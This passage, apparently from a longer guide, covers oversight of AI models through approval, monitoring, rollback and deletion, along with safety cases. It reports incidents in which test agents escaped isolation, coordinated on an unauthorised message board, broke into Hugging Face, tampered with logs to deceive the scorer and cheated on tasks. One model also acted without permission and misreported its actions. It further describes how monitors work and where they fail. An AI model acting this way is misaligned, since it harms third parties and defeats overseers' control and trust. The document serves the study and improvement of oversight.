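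These articles probably would not apply to the bank's fraud classifier, because the Act's entry on credit scoring makes an exception for fraud detection. They would probably apply to the hospital's model only if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. Following EN 304 223 would not prove compliance in either case. ETSI's *AI Act mapping and gap analysis to ETSI workplan* (2025) explains that a standard creates a presumption of conformity only if the EU has requested it and cited it in the Official Journal.

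The Act also excludes most research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, so these articles do not normally cover a model in training. Some developers have their own rules for that period. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally that might get around oversight.

### One model from approval to rollback

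Suppose a software company fine-tunes an open model to summarise the hospital's letters. Authority over the model passes from one person to another several times.

| Step | Evidence | Who decides | Possible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and data | Statement of the problem, threat analysis | Medical director; head of records for the data | Approve, narrow or refuse |
| Checkpoint | Test results, training records | Company's head of development | Continue, return to an earlier checkpoint or stop |
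| Release | Hospital's own tests, security assessment | Medical director | Release everywhere, release on one ward or send back |
| Alarm | Failed dose check, recent traces | Duty manager | Continue, restrict or stop |
| Rollback | Comparison of versions, prompt log | Head of clinical IT, with the medical director | Restore, repair or leave off |
| Retirement | Error trend, end of supplier support | Medical director | Keep, replace or withdraw |
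| Deletion | Inventory of copies, legal retention periods | Head of records | Delete, archive or quarantine |

At the first step, the hospital can still decide not to have the model. ETSI requires operators and developers to document the security risks and the problem they want to solve as part of this decision. Data custodians must ensure that the intended use suits the sensitivity of the training data. For example, the head of records might allow letters from general wards but refuse those from the HIV clinic.

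A checkpoint gate is a rule that training may continue only if the latest snapshot of the model passes set tests. The company could test each snapshot on 500 letters that mention an allergy, and stop training if any summary omits the allergy. It should set this limit in advance, because a team that has already paid for most of a training run will be tempted to accept two omissions.

A model that makes no errors in $n$ representative tests could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a true error rate as high as about $3/n$. For 500 letters this is 0.6 per cent. If 200 of the hospital's 2,000 daily letters mention an allergy, a model that passed the gate could still omit more than one allergy a day. To rule out more than one omission a month, the company would need about 18,000 test letters without an error.

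In September 2026, OpenAI decided at the release step to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), which quotes the Wall Street Journal, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. The hospital can also choose something between releasing a model and refusing it, such as a month's trial on one ward where doctors still read every letter.

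When an alarm sounds, the duty manager has to decide whether to stop the model with little information. Doctors take longer to work without the summaries, but a dose missing from a summary can injure a patient. The hospital can therefore let any duty manager stop the model without asking permission, and allow only the medical director to restart it. If the model controlled ventilators, stopping it could be as dangerous as leaving it running, and the duty manager would need a backup system to switch to.

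Restoring the approved version repairs only future summaries. Somebody also has to find the faulty ones and tell the doctors who relied on them.

### Retirement and deletion

When an organisation decommissions a model, ETSI requires it to involve the data custodians and securely delete "applicable data and configuration details". ETSI does not define "applicable", and this provision does not mention the weights, although the principle's title refers to model disposal. A separate provision on transferring a model to another organisation covers the model itself.

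The hospital would have to find the weights on both servers, the adapters, the prompts, the logs and every backup. If all the stored copies are encrypted, it can destroy the keys instead, which makes the copies unreadable. A copy that an engineer decrypted for a test and forgot would still be readable.

The hospital may also have good reasons not to delete everything. If a patient sues two years later over a missing allergy, nobody can rerun the model without its old weights. A sealed archive copy that two people have to open together would preserve the evidence, but the hospital would then have another copy to protect.

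OpenAI faced this choice in July 2026, after an internal research model had played the leading role in a break-in at another company. According to its technical report, OpenAI quarantined the model rather than deleting it. Staff moved the model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began to change the encryption keys. They also stopped training and running models derived from it. By 23 July staff had reported that everything using this family of models was shut down, but even during a company-wide emergency they had missed a little-used checkpoint, which they found later and shut down on 29 July.

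### Where RAND places monitoring

That model broke into the other company's systems before OpenAI had released it to anyone. Guidance on supervision tends to assume that a model becomes dangerous later, when it goes into use. RAND's table of controls is an example. These are the rows that matter most for supervision:

| Control family | Design | Develop | Deploy | Operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logging, auditing and observability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
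| Incident response and change management | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Output monitoring and safety checks | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runtime monitoring and anomaly detection | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Decommissioning and lifecycle documentation | Yes | No | No | Yes |

RAND counts both training and evaluation as development. A developer who follows the table would keep logs and have an incident plan during both, but might not look for anomalies while the model runs. This is reasonable for a fraud classifier, which only reads payments and returns numbers during training. An agent, however, may run programs and use a network thousands of times before its developer considers it finished.

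### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' models run with, and it relied on isolated environments to contain the models being tested. Some agents got past the isolation and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, to look for solutions to their test tasks. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July.

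OpenAI's records contained signs of this much earlier. The first message from one agent to others dates from 12 May, during a training run.

| Date | What happened | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Messages between agents, forbidden internet access | An internal team | The leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the message board |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network | A security tool, then on-call staff | Let the evaluation continue |
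| 5 July | A shared service failed after an intrusion | Monitoring systems, then incident responders | Took the service offline and repaired it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which announced it on 16 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer |
| 19–20 July | Unusual use of internal accounts | A security tool, then investigators | Stopped the evaluation and told Hugging Face |

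On 27 June, responders correctly traced the scanning to the evaluation and its message board, but advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also highlights this decision. The evaluation ran, with an interruption in early July, until staff stopped it more than three weeks later. The monitoring tool had worked, but people made the wrong decision about how to respond to its alert.

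However, stopping the tests on 27 June might not have prevented the break-in. The responders paused them on 5 July and repaired the flaws they had found, but some agents were back on the internet one day after testing resumed. It was more important to have a rule about who could approve a restart and what evidence they had to see first.

OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, but did not run them on these evaluations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company tested them on an attack it had already studied in detail, so the result is weak evidence of how they would perform on a new one. An alert would also have helped only if the response to it had been better than the one on 27 June.

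The agents' logs were not entirely reliable evidence either. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with them to deceive the program that scored the tests.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, a run continued unless staff had a reason to stop it. The two periods add up to as much as an hour, which is still long for agents that in July took less than four hours to develop a way of cheating on every task in the evaluation. OpenAI is also defining who can stop a run or approve its restart, and is working on tools that end an evaluation if nobody answers the alert.

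### The September incident

A second incident occurred during training. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report of 23 October, describes how an internal research model briefly gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration and used it to query a public chatbot. Reuters dates this to 2 September, but Press Trust of India gives 20 September, which fits better with the pause OpenAI announced late that month.

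OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. It resumed reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on 1 October. OpenAI's response was broader than in early July, when staff repaired particular flaws and carried on. This time it barred all internet access from frontier training.

OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, which suggests the summer alerts covered only part of the problem.

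### Whether a human in the loop reduces the risk

ETSI and the EU assume that people can catch a system's errors if they have the right tools and training, though Article 14 of the AI Act warns about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured this in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students watched instruments in a simple flight simulator, some with a computer aid that pointed out events. The aid was usually right but occasionally missed an event. Students with the aid responded correctly to 59 per cent of the events it missed, compared with 97 per cent for students without it.

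Experts are also susceptible to automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. The gap is too large for a hospital to treat a doctor's signature as an independent check, although these comparisons do not show how well the radiologists would have classified the same images without suggestions.

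Rare errors are hard to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools among other objects, a task similar to screening baggage. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. As the hospital's model improves, its errors will become rarer, and its doctors' checking will become more like the search for rare targets.

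Heavy workloads make people less responsive to warnings. Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied electronic reminders to 112 primary-care clinicians in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017). Clinicians were 30 per cent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder in the same visit. The study was observational, so some of the drop may have occurred because sicker patients trigger more reminders.

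If checking a summary against its letter takes two minutes, checking 2,000 takes about 67 hours, a full day's work for more than eight people. If a hospital promises these checks but doesn't pay for the staff time, staff will probably sign off on summaries without checking them.

Human review can work well if someone plans which cases get more of the reviewers' time. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI)* (Lång et al., 2023) reports the first results of a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women. In the usual procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software scored the images for cancer risk, and generally only those with the highest scores went to two radiologists, while one read each of the rest. Radiologists detected 244 cancers in this group, compared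 with 203 in the usual procedure, and did 44 per cent fewer readings.

### Automated reviewers

Nobody could read everything 1,200 agents do as it happens. OpenAI now has software do the first review, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the order of events. Staff receive the alerts that remain. The scheme adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the inference it covers.

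An automated reviewer does not get tired and can react in seconds. But it may have the same blind spots as the model it checks, especially if one company trained both on similar data. It also raises false alarms, and if each one stops a training run for an hour, researchers will press for a higher alarm threshold.

A monitoring system may leave the final decision to a person who has a reason to ignore the alarm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees used for long tasks. The model behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had missed, so the company paused access, added a monitor, and then partly restored access. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm seems false. When OpenAI replayed earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught many more unwanted actions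 than before. The company judged the ones they missed to be minor. But the user wants the task finished and, after enough false alarms, may click "continue" without looking. It would be safer if someone who does not need the result decided how to respond to severe alerts.

### Evaluators from outside

People who can stop a training run usually work for the company that loses money when it stops. Outside evaluators have less to lose from an unwelcome finding. OpenAI invited two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the July incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days.

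Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June, the repair of 5 July and the discovery on 19 July. The investigators could therefore independently describe what the agents did, but the public account of how staff responded comes mainly from OpenAI.

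On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for Apollo, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine, among other things, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions and whether monitors would detect such reasoning. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information from their reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. They may publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently.

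Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Even with full access, the assessors would be auditors rather than supervisors unless they could also stop a run. Auditors can still be useful, and in October METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

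### Safety cases for training runs

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used them. The developer must present evidence that the system is safe, rather than wait for others to show that it is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers use safety cases for both development and deployment decisions.

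*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument a developer could make for a model's safety. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. The second is that control measures would prevent one even if the model tried to cause it. The third is that the model is trustworthy, and the fourth relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have proved credible. The inability argument is becoming harder to make. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance.

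On 28 September, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It called full safety cases an aspiration and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the initial guidelines: developers should attack their own test environments to find gaps, store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and run live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

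A safety case for continuing a run might claim that the model will not harm anyone outside the company. That claim could rest on three others: the model cannot reach the internet, a monitor would notice if it did, and somebody would then stop it in time. Each needs its own evidence, such as attempted break-outs for the first, tests with planted incidents for the second and unannounced drills for the third. For OpenAI's evaluation in July, a safety case would have exposed a gap in the second claim, because the chain-of-thought monitors were switched off. The decision of 27 June would have cast doubt on the third.

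Developers should not treat such safeguards as independent without evidence. If isolation fails in one run in 100 and the monitor misses one escape in 10, multiplying the two rates gives one unnoticed escape in 1,000 runs. But a model that is good at finding flaws may defeat both safeguards, as the attempts to tamper with logs suggest, and the true figure could then be close to one in 100. Unlike an aircraft's design, which stays fixed while engineers assess it, a model changes throughout training, so a case written for one checkpoint may not hold for the next.

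Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety assurance, argue that existing work on safety cases for frontier AI needs new foundations. Mowshowitz is unsure whether OpenAI's proposal would be enough, but thinks fully implementing it would be far better than current practice. The initial guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not model use by employees or customers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) goes further. The company says it has introduced safety cases and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, "may" review the decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes internal bodies with similar tasks at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. So the company that wants to continue a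 run still writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough.

OpenAI has since suggested that companies share some of these rules. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want every developer to prove that it has adequate safeguards before its models pass an agreed level of capability. At the first such level, the criteria would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI has published its own models' scores on this measure, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.
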